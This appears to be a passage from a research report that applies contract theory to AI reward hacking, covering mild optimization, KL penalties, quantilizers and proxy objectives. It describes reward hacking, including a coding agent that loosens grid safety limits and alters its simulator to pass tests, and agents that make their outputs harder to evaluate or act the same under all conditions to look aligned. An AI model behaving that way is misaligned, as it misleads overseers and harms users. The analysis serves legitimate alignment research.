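In the journal version, Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2018) again report a statistically significant trade-off only for workers on a flat wage. They attribute this to piece-rate workers already producing close to their limit, so that the bonus could not speed them up much. The factories, not the researchers, had chosen the base pay, so other differences between workplaces could have contributed, although managers said the two groups of workers were similar.

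The experiment is better evidence that a strong incentive on one task can harm another than that weak incentives are the right remedy. Hong and colleagues did not ask whether the bonus was profitable, and a factory might accept more defects in exchange for 29 percent more output. The clearest harm came from adding a strong incentive where there had been none, so it is little evidence about the effect of reducing a strong incentive to a moderate one. Hossain and List had earlier tested a quantity bonus in one of the same factories, on tasks where managers could observe quality, and found no loss of quality. That result supports Tirole's remedy of closer monitoring at least as much as it supports weak incentives.

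### Neglect and damage

A hurried worker who leaves a label crooked neglects the unmeasured task. Other agents actively destroy something of value that already existed. Holmström and Milgrom mention factory workers on piece rates who abuse the machines they share. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite a repair shop that paid its mechanics for completed repairs, which encouraged them to mislead customers about what needed fixing.

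In *The Proper Scope of Government* (1997), Oliver Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny focus on how cost-cutting can damage quality, with private prisons as their main application. A private contractor keeps what it saves, so it has a reason to make any saving the contract does not forbid, even if the loss of quality is greater than the saving. A public manager keeps little of the saving, so has less reason to cut costs at the expense of quality. But this weak incentive also gives the manager less reason to find ways of improving quality, so Hart, Shleifer and Vishny do not recommend public provision everywhere.

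Suppose each unit of cost-cutting effort e saves 1 and destroys quality worth 0.6, at an effort cost of e²/2. A contractor who keeps a share b of the savings and ignores quality chooses e = b, which gives a surplus of 0.4b − b²/2. The surplus is 0.08 at b = 0.4 but −0.10 at b = 1, so under the full-strength incentive the public would be better off with no cost-cutting.

The contractor in this example doesn't care about quality, so s is zero, yet weakening the incentive still helps. A weaker incentive reduces neglect only if the agent then does some of the unmeasured work unprompted, but it reduces damage as long as the agent does less of the damaging activity, because the quality was already there. The robot that breaks a vase while carrying boxes is like the cost-cutting contractor. Even if its objective gives no weight to vases, it does less harm when it carries fewer boxes, or carries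 them only along routes that people ordinarily use.

### Omitted features of the world

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield were early to apply the multitask model to AI. They write that a designer may think of fetching coffee as one task when it is really two: getting the coffee and not harming anyone in the break room. Besides suggesting a weaker reward for speed in self-driving cars, they propose that designers should sometimes leave an easily measured outcome out of the reward altogether, which is the AI version of the homeowner's flat fee. But the flat fee worked because the builder was willing to put in the hours anyway and to follow instructions about how to use them. A designer who removes a reward needs some other way to get the AI to do the work and follow instructions.

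In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a person who values all L attributes of the world and a robot whose proxy objective includes only some of them. A resource constraint limits the levels the attributes can reach together. The paper proves that if the robot's optimization converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could trade a little of it for more of an attribute in the proxy.

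Their example is a video feed with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The person's utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement. Suppose the feed starts with 1 each of revenue and engagement and 7 each of diversity and well-being, and the system then shifts resources evenly toward revenue and engagement.

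| Stage | Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Stopping partway is best, even though the system isn't optimizing for diversity or well-being, because the feed already had plenty of both and the system was using them up. This is the most favourable theoretical result for mild optimization in the multitask literature. But the proxy rises throughout, so the developer can't use it to tell when to stop.

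Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem is more alarming. It gives conditions under which optimizing any incomplete proxy eventually pushes utility below any given level. One condition is that the feasible states above any given level of utility form a bounded set, so one attribute cannot increase forever without reducing total utility. The other is that an attribute the proxy omits can fall far enough. The size of the loss depends largely on this second condition. In the video feed, diversity cannot fall below zero, and utility ends only about 2 points below its starting value. If community well-being could fall to −1,000, the same logic would permit a disaster. NeurIPS's meta-review of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) mentions a concern about whether the results apply to current real-world settings. That probably depends on how far the omitted attributes can fall.

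The paper supports remedies such as avoiding impact on the world (a kind of mild optimization) and letting people revise the proxy as the work goes on.

### An agent with a fixed budget

Jiacheng Wang and Jinbin Huang's *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, which brings the multitask model to reward hacking, rests on five axioms:

1. The quality of an output has at least two dimensions.
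2. The evaluation covers fewer dimensions than quality has.
3. The agent's behaviour responds to the evaluation.
4. The agent divides a finite budget of resources among the dimensions.
5. When the agent has several tools, each tool adds a dimension of quality, and so does some fraction of the pairs of tools.

Their main proposition, which requires only the first four, is that the agent will put less into every dimension the evaluation omits than the best division of the same budget would, and that overall quality will suffer as a result.

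The agent in this model gives some weight to what the evaluation omits. Wang and Huang assume that the evaluation drives part of the agent's behaviour and that the principal's real goals, which the agent has partly absorbed, drive the rest. They call the first part the alignment gap and write it as λ, but this report uses G because λ already stands for optimization strength. A dimension with true importance w has weight (1 − G) × w in the agent's choices if nobody evaluates it. If the evaluation rewards it at rate r, its weight is G × r + (1 − G) × w.

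Suppose two dimensions are equally important, the evaluation covers only one of them, and w and r both equal 1. If quality on each dimension is the square root of the resources it gets, the agent divides its budget in proportion to the squares of the two weights.

| Alignment gap G | Share of budget for the omitted dimension | Total quality, as a share of the best possible |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100% |
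| 0.5 | 20% | 95% |
| 0.8 | 4% | 83% |
| 1 | 0% | 71% |

This neglect is mild compared with the damage in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. Unless G is 1, doubling the budget doubles what the omitted dimension receives, so a more capable agent does better on both dimensions. Even when G is 1, the agent produces something of value and destroys nothing.

The model is also a poor argument for mild optimization. The agent always spends its whole budget, so halving all its weights changes nothing. Halving its computing power reduces quality on both dimensions but does not change how it divides resources between them. Only a smaller G shifts resources to the omitted dimension, and this requires an agent that has absorbed more of the real goal. Wang and Huang accordingly recommend broader evaluation and better absorption of the principal's goals, which they regard as complementary, but they do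 not recommend optimizing less.

Their second axiom is also a stronger assumption than it looks. Wang and Huang argue that a reward model with a single score covers only one dimension, however sophisticated it is, so nearly all of quality goes unevaluated. But in their model the principal's objective is itself a single number, the weighted sum of all the dimensions. If a single score tracked that sum perfectly, an agent optimizing it would choose the best division. The proposition therefore depends on some dimensions having no effect on the score, which is plausible for many real reward models but doesn't follow from the number of scores.

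The fifth axiom supports the prediction that evaluation covers a smaller share of the dimensions of quality as an agent gets more tools. Suppose one pair of tools in five interacts in a way that matters, and developers write two checks for each tool. With 10 tools there are at least 19 dimensions, and 20 checks could cover them. With 100 tools there are at least 1,090 dimensions and only 200 checks. Wang and Huang prove that the share covered falls towards zero as tools multiply, unless spending on evaluation grows at least as fast as the square of the number of tools. They suggest testing the prediction by giving the same model more tools and measuring whether its work deteriorates on qualities that nobody evaluates.

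Wang and Huang also conjecture that a sufficiently capable agent would spend some of its budget on making its outputs harder to evaluate. Once an agent reaches that level, greater capability could leave the principal worse off. They acknowledge that they have only a partial argument for the conjecture. Human agents already do something similar. Holmström and Milgrom mention a teacher in South Carolina who passed test answers to students to improve her performance rating. This made the scores less informative and took time from teaching.

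### Whether an AI system's tasks compete

All of these models except the example drawn from Baker need some form of competition between what the measure counts and what it omits. Wang and Huang justify this by pointing out that all computation is finite, but the limit matters only if the agent reaches it. A chat assistant that reviews a job application letter in 200 words may be able to write another 200, and then checking the facts more fully need not mean paying less attention to tone. A coding agent near the end of a long task is more like the builder. If it has room for only a few more steps, every step it uses to pass the tests is one it cannot use to make the code readable.

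Flattery and candour compete for another reason. An assistant cannot tell the applicant in the same reply that a weak letter is excellent and that it needs rewriting, and no amount of extra computing would change this. Here the constraint is on which combinations of qualities one output can have. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) uses constraints of this general kind in a model of AI outputs and compares them with the substitute and complementary tasks of contract theory. This seems a better translation of γ than a budget of effort, because it allows tasks to compete even if the agent never gets tired. (What else might limit an AI agent in the way that effort cost limits a person is a separate matter.)

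Effort aimed at an evaluated quality can also improve an unevaluated one. Wang and Huang give the example of reasoning, which can make an answer both more accurate and more coherent. They say this reduces the distortion but doesn't remove it, as long as some omitted quality is imperfectly correlated with everything the evaluation covers. But how strong an incentive should be depends on the overall balance, and under Holmström and Milgrom's formula it should be stronger where the measured and unmeasured tasks are complements.

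The balance may also change during AI training. A coding model that starts out failing most of its tests will usually have to write better code to pass more of them. Once it passes nearly all of them honestly, writing code that recognizes the tests may be an easier way to pass the rest. If so, γ starts below zero and rises above it as λ increases, and the right advice is to optimize hard at first and then stop. A contract with a constant γ cannot represent this change. A changing γ would fit the pattern the survey of reward hacking describes, in which score and quality rise together early in training and separate later.

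### What could replace professional pride

When tasks do compete, the case for weak incentives on neglected work depends on s. In people, s has several sources, including the fear of blame and the conscience that lead a person to walk around the vase. Hong and colleagues assume that factory workers have some concern for their employer and would be bored doing nothing. An AI system could have something that works like s only through dispositions learned in training.

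The chat assistant has such a disposition before anyone optimizes it for the proxy, since 80 percent of its replies in the earlier example are candid. Lowering λ most resembles lowering b in this respect. The penalty for leaving the base distribution acts like the agent's own concern, and reducing the score's weight relative to that penalty gives the penalty more influence.

However, a base distribution is a less reliable source of s than pride. It contains whatever habits earlier training left, including bad ones such as the assistant's occasional flattery, and a smaller λ preserves those too. For a task people rarely do, such as coordinating a hundred software tools, the base distribution may contain hardly any careful work to preserve.

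Wang and Huang propose estimating how much of the real goal an agent has absorbed by comparing its behaviour with and without evaluation. In principle, a developer could then judge whether that amount is enough to rely on. But a model that treated both conditions as possible evaluations would behave the same way in both, and the developer would wrongly conclude that it had absorbed the goal.

Another way to supply s is to base the reward on more outcomes. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that a system for tagging photographs on a social network might also be rewarded for the size of the network or penalized for bad publicity, since offensive mistakes would affect both. This resembles the franchisee's stake in the restaurant. But these rewards are also proxies, and a system could learn to pursue publicity in ways nobody wanted.

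Training on a proxy, unlike selection at run time, changes an AI model's dispositions, an effect the contract models leave out. In the worked example, s is constant. A builder who gets a bonus for speed cuts corners but still knows and cares what a neat joint looks like, and will make neat joints again if the homeowner cancels the bonus. If training lowers s from 0.5 to 0.3, the developer's best choice changes from half power to full power, and reducing the pressure afterwards recovers little of the neglected work. A developer who trains on the proxy and wants to rely on the model's existing good habits therefore has to limit the pressure from the start.

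## What takes the place of effort cost in an AI agent

A developer who wants to limit the pressure on a model might copy the buyer and reduce the reward. This works for the buyer because the contractor bears an effort cost. If that cost is e²/2, halving the contractor's share b halves its effort.

Without an effort cost, scaling down an agent's reward does not change its choice unless the reward falls to zero. An agent that simply maximizes its score, and can choose among plans scoring 4, 7 and 10, will choose the third. It will still choose the third if the developer halves the scores to 2, 3.5 and 5, or divides them by a thousand. The same is true under uncertainty, because halving every score also halves every expected score and leaves their order unchanged. If every score is zero, the plans tie and the agent's choice is arbitrary rather than moderate.

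Reinforcement learning changes a model gradually, so the size of the reward can affect how long training takes. In the simplest methods, each update to the model is proportional to the reward, so halving the reward halves the updates, and training takes about twice as long to reach the same result. Some methods divide each reward by the spread of rewards in its batch, which cancels the effect of the halving.

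### Reward as a training signal

A wage is also something the contractor wants, but a trained model may not want its reward. Alex Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. Suppose a trainer presses a reward button each time a robot puts trash in a bin. The robot was probably processing information about trash at that moment, so training strengthens its tendency to find trash and bin it. This doesn't guarantee that the robot will come to pursue the button.

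Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward, and argues that training will not in general produce one. Selecting for high reward doesn't guarantee an agent that pursues reward, since evolution selected for reproductive fitness but produced people who mostly pursue other things.

In a note added in 2023, Turner limited the argument to model-free policy-gradient methods such as PPO and REINFORCE, which adjust behaviour directly and do not plan with a model of the environment. According to the forum question *when is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer Gwern disputed the argument, replying that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Turner has since conceded that language models learn about reward before reinforcement learning begins,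 so training could strengthen any reward-seeking thoughts they have.

The dispute makes little difference to the comparison with contracts, because on either view the agent has nothing to weigh against the score. If Turner is right, a smaller reward cannot make a deployed assistant try less hard, because the assistant is not working for reward and usually receives none after training. If Gwern is right about some system, that system is like the agent with three plans and will pursue half the reward as hard as it would the full reward.

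### A price on leaving the base distribution

A KL penalty supplies the missing cost. The developer then maximizes

λ × (average score) − (KL divergence from the base distribution)

The formula for the best distribution comes from weighing gains against costs at the margin, as a contractor does. Let p₀ be a reply's base probability and p its new one. A little more probability on that reply adds λ times its score to the objective and costs ln(p/p₀) + 1. At the best distribution, the gain minus the cost is the same for every reply, since otherwise the developer could do better by moving probability from one reply to another. So ln(p/p₀) equals λ times the score plus a constant, which gives

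p = p₀ × e^(λ × score) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) goes through these steps with a Lagrange multiplier. A proof in *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) shows that the solution is unique, because any other distribution falls short in proportion to its KL divergence from this one.

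The size of the reward now matters. Halving the scores at λ = 1 cuts the chat assistant's share of flattering replies from 40 to 29 percent.

Researchers in several fields found this formula independently, as Dymetman (2026) recounts in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*. Physicists call it the Boltzmann distribution. In control theory, Todorov obtained it in 2007 for problems where the control cost is a KL divergence, which is close to treating the penalty as effort.

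The match with effort is exact when base scores follow a normal distribution. With mean 0 and variance 1, the density at score x is proportional to e^(−x²/2). Multiplying by e^(λx) changes the exponent to

−x²/2 + λx = −(x − λ)²/2 + λ²/2

This is the same bell curve, now centred on λ. The leftover term, λ²/2, doesn't depend on x, so it is ln Z. Dymetman shows that the KL divergence equals λ times the new average score minus ln Z, which here is λ² − λ²/2, or λ²/2. Raising the average score by g therefore requires a KL divergence of g²/2, and no other distribution reaches the same average with a smaller divergence. A contractor with effort cost e²/2 who keeps a share b faces the same problem, with e in place of g and b in place of λ.

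| Optimization strength λ | Average score | KL divergence | Share of base behaviour that scores at least this well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 16% |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.3% |
| 3 | 3 | 4.5 | 0.13% |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 0.003% |

If the base scores have variance σ² instead of 1, the equivalent of effort cost for a gain of g is g²/(2σ²). A model whose base scores hardly vary therefore resembles a contractor with a high effort cost.

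### Where the penalty differs from effort

The contractor bears the effort cost, and the buyer cannot remove it and has to compensate the contractor for it. Economists subtract it from the surplus because a real person finds the work tiring. The developer, by contrast, chose the size of the KL penalty and can remove it, and nobody experiences the penalty as a burden.

The penalty also rules out any reply to which the base distribution gives zero probability, however large λ is, whereas enough money might persuade a contractor to learn a new trade. This limit is mostly theoretical for language models, which give almost every string of words some tiny probability. Real training also only approximates the formula, which *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes as an idealized form of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. The penalty may also stop rising. For the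 chat assistant, even constant flattery incurs a penalty of only 1.61, so a large enough λ makes nearly constant flattery worthwhile.

Somebody does have to pay for computing. If base scores follow a standard normal distribution, the best of 16 candidate replies scores about 1.8 on average, the best of a thousand about 3.2 and the best of a million about 4.9, so each further point takes many times more computing than the last. A developer who pays for the candidates will generate fewer if it values the score half as much, just as a contractor does less work at half pay. But the developer makes that choice, not the AI system, and will generate more candidates as computing gets cheaper. Training on the score also makes much of the expense a one-time cost, after which a high-scoring reply may cost no more to produce than a low-scoring one.

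### Why softer is not automatically better

With a KL penalty, lowering λ softens an AI system's behaviour much as lowering b softens a contractor's. Whether the developer should lower λ depends on how the true objective changes as behaviour moves away from the base distribution.

Suppose clarity and flattery vary independently across base replies, each normally distributed with variance 1, and the score is their sum. Optimizing at strength λ raises the average of each by λ. If users gain 1 from a unit of clarity and lose 0.5 from a unit of flattery, true value rises by 0.5λ, so the developer should optimize without limit, even though this also increases flattery. If users instead lose 1.5 from a unit of flattery, true value falls by 0.5λ and the best strength is zero. If the two effects cancel exactly, all strengths are equally good. No values for these gains and losses make an intermediate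 strength better than all others. The same holds whenever true value is linear in normally distributed features, however many of them the score omits.

The multitask example from contract theory behaves similarly. Half power gave the highest surplus there, but the surplus subtracts the agent's effort cost. If we count only what the buyer receives, half power is worth 0.83, full power 1.00, and a power of 2 would be worth 2.00. The agent's effort cost therefore made half power best, and the neglected task alone would not have.

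Moderate incentives still do worse than the extremes when the unmeasured task is twice as valuable to the buyer. The buyer then gets 1.50 from flat pay, 1.33 from half power, 1.00 from full power and 2.00 from a power of 2, so the buyer should offer either no incentive or the strongest one possible.

A defender of mild optimization could answer that moving away from the base distribution is a real loss. Developers use the KL penalty partly to keep a model's language fluent, and if fluency deteriorates faster and faster as λ rises, a moderate λ will be best. This is a good argument, but it assumes that fluency is part of the true objective and that the damage accelerates, and neither assumption follows from the score being incomplete.

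### Accelerating harm and rare disasters

A simple example shows how accelerating harm produces a best strength. Let the score x be the amount of detail in a reply, relative to the average base reply. Suppose the true value is x − 0.25x², so a little more detail helps but a lot makes the answer hard to find. If x is normally distributed with variance 1, the average of x² at strength λ is λ² + 1, and the expected true value is λ − 0.25(λ² + 1).

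| λ | Average score | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.25 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 4 | −0.25 |
| 6 | 6 | −3.25 |

The best strength is λ = 2. By λ = 4 the benefit has disappeared, and by λ = 6 users are much worse off than if the developer had never optimized.

In general, a small increase in λ changes expected true value at a rate equal to the covariance between the score and true value at the current strength. In the example of clarity and flattery, this covariance is constant. In the present example, it starts at 1 and falls by 0.5 for each unit of λ, reaching zero at the best strength. A developer therefore needs to know whether higher-scoring replies are still better among those the system gives now, which can't be inferred from a strong correlation in the base distribution.

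Rare disasters can also make moderate optimization best, even if ordinary behaviour only improves with more optimization. Suppose, again for illustration, that the score equals true value for ordinary behaviour, with mean 0 and variance 1, but that one time in a million the base system finds an exploit that scores 10 and has a true value of −100.

| λ | Chance of the exploit | Expected true value |
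|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.013% | 0.49 |
| 1 | 1.3% | −0.33 |
| 1.5 | 51% | −50.8 |
| 2 | 98.5% | −98.5 |

The exploit becomes common abruptly as the optimization strength λ increases. At λ = 0.5, a developer who inspected a thousand replies would probably not see it once, but at λ = 1.5 it makes up half of all behaviour. This is a better argument for mild optimization than anything in the multitask model, and it doesn't require an effort cost. However, it applies only if the score rates some exploit far above ordinary behaviour.

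### How much information a safe objective needs

Henrik Marklund, Alex Infanger and Benjamin Van Roy argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that disaster is the normal result when a sufficiently capable agent optimizes a fixed proxy. In their model, the proxy scores outcomes regardless of how the agent brings them about. The agent knows its environment and chooses the policy with the highest expected score.

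They define catastrophe as performance below a threshold set somewhere between the results of two robots. One runs on an untrained neural network and will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The other is superintelligent and has an arbitrary objective. Because it is competent, it will rearrange the world to suit that objective, and the result will probably be worth almost nothing to people.

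One of their examples is a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its proxy rewards it for preventing outages and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them. It then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. The designer could forbid both tricks after discovering them, but there are too many possible tricks to list in advance.

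The main theorem gives the least information about the true objective that the proxy must contain for performance to stay above the threshold:

information ≥ (1 / attainability) × D

For each outcome, there is some chance that a capable agent could bring it about if it tried, averaged over the environments it might face. Attainability is the highest of these averages. D is the KL divergence between two coin tosses. The first comes up heads with probability equal to the threshold, and the second with a probability slightly above the value of pursuing an arbitrary objective. If these probabilities are 0.5 and 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If attainability is one in a billion, the proxy needs at least 4 billion bits, or about 500 megabytes.

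Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy have far larger amounts of information in mind. An outcome for the coding agent is a complete record of future prompts, data and logs, so specifying one safe outcome might take terabytes. Most safe outcomes will be unattainable, so the designer would need to specify millions or billions of them.

The theorem assumes that the values of different outcomes are statistically independent of each other and of what the agent can attain. An agent that learned that a blackout at 3:00 is bad would learn nothing from this about a blackout at 3:01. The paper acknowledges this limitation and proves a second version, in which outcomes fall into known clusters. All outcomes in a cluster have the same value, and the values of different clusters are independent.

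In this version, the bound depends on how likely it is that the agent can attain at least one outcome in a cluster. The paper argues that this may be just as unlikely as attaining a single outcome, because it assumes that outcomes in the same cluster are either all attainable or all unattainable. That assumption seems doubtful for broad clusters. An enormous number of detailed records are compatible with the grid staying up all week, and a capable agent could almost certainly bring about one of them. If attainability is close to 1, the bound in the numerical example shrinks to about 4 bits. The theorem is therefore convincing if human values are scattered almost without pattern across outcomes, but it gives little reason to believe that they are.

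### Goldilocks' Law

The paper's positive result bears more directly on mild optimization. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy add the same KL penalty, with λ as the weight on the score, and use an even mixture of the best policies available to an agent that knows nothing as the base distribution. Under their "Goldilocks' Law", however little information about the true objective the designer can supply, optimizing some proxy within that limit does better than the base distribution at some λ above zero.

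The proof uses a proxy made by shrinking the true objective by some factor and adding random noise, which leaves the two slightly correlated. As λ rises from zero, true value therefore rises at first, at a rate equal to the shrinkage factor times the variance of true value among the base policies. With a factor of 0.1 and a variance of 0.04, the rate is 0.004 per unit of λ. If the conditions of the information theorem also hold and the base distribution covers every policy, weakly optimizing this proxy helps slightly, but optimizing it without limit is catastrophic.

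The proof requires a finite number of policies and outcomes, and some chance that the base policies differ in true value. It shows only that a suitable proxy and strength exist. A designer who already has a proxy cannot tell from the theorem whether it is suitable, how large λ can safely be, or whether the benefit will be noticeable. A proxy that is negatively correlated with the true objective does harm as soon as λ rises above zero. The paper's claim that the right amount of constraint yields "valuable outcomes" goes further than the theorem supports.

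The theorem's base distribution is also safer than a real one. It is harmless because the agent knows nothing about its environment. The paper treats the two usual restraints, penalizing departures from a pretrained model and early stopping, as ways to limit what an agent learns about its environment. But a pretrained language model already knows a lot about the world, so a developer who keeps a system close to one cannot rely on ignorance for safety.

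### When the base distribution is biased

A poor base distribution can justify a stronger reward. In *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, Haichuan Wang and colleagues model alignment as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader first commits to a reward model and the language model then responds with the KL-penalized optimum. An appendix compares this game with a classical contract model. The reward model corresponds to the contract and the language model's reply to the outcome, while the KL penalty takes the place of the agent's cost of acting.

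Their example is a model that answers a political question with a left-leaning reply 90 percent of the time and a neutral one 10 percent of the time. The user values the left-leaning reply at 1 and the neutral one at 2. If the reward equals the user's utility and λ = 1, the neutral share rises only to 23 percent and average utility is 1.23. If the leader exaggerates the difference by offering rewards of 0 and 3, the neutral share rises to 69 percent and average utility to 1.69. Widening the gap from 1 to 3 has the same effect as tripling λ, so the original system was optimizing too mildly. But the example leaves out the problem that mild optimization is meant to solve, because the leader knows exactly what the user wants.

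Haichuan Wang and colleagues require every reward to lie between 0 and a bound B, because unlimited rewards could lead to reward hacking. They prove that the best reward within those limits gives B to replies whose utility is above a threshold and 0 to those below it. The threshold equals the average utility that the system ends up delivering.

Suppose the base model gives replies worth 0, 1 and 2 to the user with probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 percent, and let λ = 1 and B = 3. Stretching the utilities to fill the permitted range, with rewards of 0, 1.5 and 3, raises average utility from 0.5 to 1.36. The threshold reward, which gives 3 to the best reply and nothing to the others, raises it to 1.48, so average utility depends on the shape of the reward as well as its strength.

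The bound also means that no reply can become more than e^(λB) times as likely as it was in the base distribution, which is about 20 times in this example. Quantilizers have a similar guarantee. The one-in-a-million exploit could therefore occur at most about 20 times in a million, even if the reward model gave it the highest possible reward, and its expected loss would be about 0.002. A strong but bounded reward can thus keep the expected loss from rare disasters small without making the system too cautious overall.

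Haichuan Wang and colleagues steered the replies of Qwen3-8B and Llama3-8B as the models wrote them. They first found the λ at which the ordinary reward worked best before reward hacking or incoherence set in, then used that λ for every method, so gains over the ordinary reward don't come simply from a badly chosen λ. In one test, the average reward was 2.95 for the base model, 3.10 with the ordinary reward, and 3.37 with a smoothed version of the threshold reward. Simply capping the reward gave 2.96, because it erased differences among good replies.

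The same reward model guided and scored the replies, so part of the improvement could be reward hacking. To check this, the researchers used GPT-4 to compare replies, and it rated those from the threshold method at least as good as those from the ordinary reward about 67 percent of the time. This is weaker support than it sounds because ties count as successes, so two equally good methods would score above 50 percent.

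The method also depends on the reward model ranking replies correctly. If it ranks flattery above candour, as in the chat assistant example, the threshold reward gives flattering replies the full 3 points and candid ones none. At λ = 1, this makes 83 percent of replies flattering instead of 40 percent. The bound stops a rare exploit from becoming common, but it does little to contain a fault already common in the base distribution.

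## Quantilizers and satisficers compared with capped contracts

A bounded reward combined with a KL penalty limits how much more likely any reply can become, and a quantilizer imposes this kind of limit directly. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the design in a 2016 workshop paper, which MIRI's *New paper* summarizes. The design comes with a proof about hidden harm, which gives mild optimization a justification that doesn't depend on the analogy with contracts.

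### Choosing at random from the best plans

A quantilizer, as defined earlier, picks at random from the top fraction q of its base distribution, ranked by the proxy. The base distribution could be the plans a person might try, weighted by how likely a person is to try them. With four plans and q = 0.2, the result might look like this:

| Plan | Proxy score | Base probability | Quantilizer's probability |
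|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| B | 7 | 0.09 | 0.45 |
| C | 5 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| D | 2 | 0.60 | 0 |

Plans A and B have a combined probability of 0.10, so the quantilizer keeps another 0.10 from plan C and then multiplies each probability it kept by five. A maximizer would always choose plan A.

No plan can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was, and the guarantee follows from this. Let P(a) be a plan's base probability, Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer, and c(a) its hidden cost, meaning the amount (zero or more) by which the proxy overstates its true value. Since Q(a) is at most P(a)/q for every plan,

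sum of Q(a) × c(a) ≤ (1/q) × sum of P(a) × c(a)

The quantilizer's expected hidden harm is therefore at most 1/q times that of the base distribution, whichever plans carry it. If plan A hides a harm of 100 and the other plans hide none, the expected harm is 1 under the base distribution, 5 under the quantilizer and 100 under the maximizer.

Taylor also proved that no other method with the same protection achieves a higher average proxy score. To keep the hidden cost within 1/q times the base level for every possible hidden cost, a method cannot make any plan more than 1/q times as likely, because the whole cost might lie in that plan. A quantilizer achieves the best average score within this limit by giving the top plans as much probability as the limit allows. A best-of-N system that returns the best of 10 draws also makes no plan more than 10 times as likely, since it can only return a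 plan it has drawn. But if base scores follow a standard normal distribution, its average score is 1.54, compared with 1.75 for a quantilizer with q = 0.1.

### How small q should be

Suppose that base scores follow a standard normal distribution and the base distribution's expected hidden cost is 0.1. The guaranteed value is the average proxy score minus the largest hidden cost the theorem allows.

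| q | Average proxy score | Largest expected hidden cost | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 0.18 | 1.46 | 0.56 | 0.90 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 10.00 | −7.33 |

The best q is about 0.18. In the worst case, all the hidden cost lies among the plans that the quantilizer keeps. Keeping more plans then lowers both the expected cost and the average score, and it raises the guaranteed value as long as the extra plans score above that value. So at the best q, the lowest score kept equals the guaranteed value, about 0.90.

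The actual outcome may be much better than the worst case. If the hidden cost is unrelated to the score, it stays at 0.1 for every q, and a quantilizer with q = 0.01 achieves a value of 2.57. In that case, a developer who chooses q = 0.18 gives up more than a point of value to protect against a hidden cost concentrated among the top plans.

The protection is most useful against rare exploits with very high scores. In the earlier example, one base plan in a million scored 10 and had a true value of −100. With q = 0.01, a quantilizer would choose that plan once in 10,000 times, for an expected true value of about 2.65. A KL-penalized system could not do better than about 0.6 at any λ. Under the penalty, a plan's probability grows exponentially with its score, whereas a quantilizer's choice does not depend on how far a plan scores above the cut-off.

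### Contracts for the worst case

Holmström and Milgrom's multitask argument requires tasks that compete and an agent that does some unmeasured work unprompted. Taylor's guarantee for quantilizers requires neither, so it holds even if the agent finds every plan equally easy and cares only about the proxy. The drawback of this generality is that the guarantee may protect against harm that would never have happened. A buyer using the multitask model estimates how much unmeasured work a bonus would displace, while a quantilizer's designer only needs an upper limit on the average hidden harm from ordinary behaviour.

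Contract theory also has a worst-case result. *Robustness and Linear Contracts* (Carroll, 2015) considers a buyer who knows only some of the actions an agent could take. Suppose one known action produces 1,500 on average and costs the agent 100 in effort. If the buyer pays the agent a third of output, this action leaves the agent with 400 on average. The agent will switch to an unknown action only if it leaves at least as much, so the agent's pay must average at least 400. The buyer keeps twice what the agent receives, and so is sure of at least 800 on average.

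Carroll proves that a linear contract like this one, which pays a fixed share of output, gives the best guarantee of any single contract. The best share is the square root of the ratio of effort cost to output. Here it is about 0.26, which guarantees the buyer about 825.

| | Linear contract | Quantilizer |
|---|---|---|
| The principal knows | Some of the agent's possible actions, with their costs and likely output | A base distribution and a limit on its average hidden cost |
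| The principal does not know | What else the agent can do | Which plans carry the hidden cost |
| The principal can measure | Output, which is all it wants | Only the proxy |
| Protection | The agent gains only when the principal gains | No plan becomes more than 1/q times as likely |

Carroll's result gives little support to mild optimization because the buyer in the model can measure everything it wants. Carroll says the model does not suit cases where an agent could gain a great deal from undesirable actions, such as stealing all the output. Reward hacking resembles those cases because the exploit raises the agent's score while harming the principal.

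The reason the share is below 1 is also different. Carroll assumes the buyer cannot pay the agent less than zero. Without this limit, the buyer would again do best to sell the agent the whole project, with an incentive power of 1. Sharing output is therefore a way to limit the agent's pay. With no effort cost, the formula gives a share of zero, and the buyer relies on Carroll's assumption that an indifferent agent does whatever the buyer prefers. A developer can't assume this about an AI system without assuming away the alignment problem.

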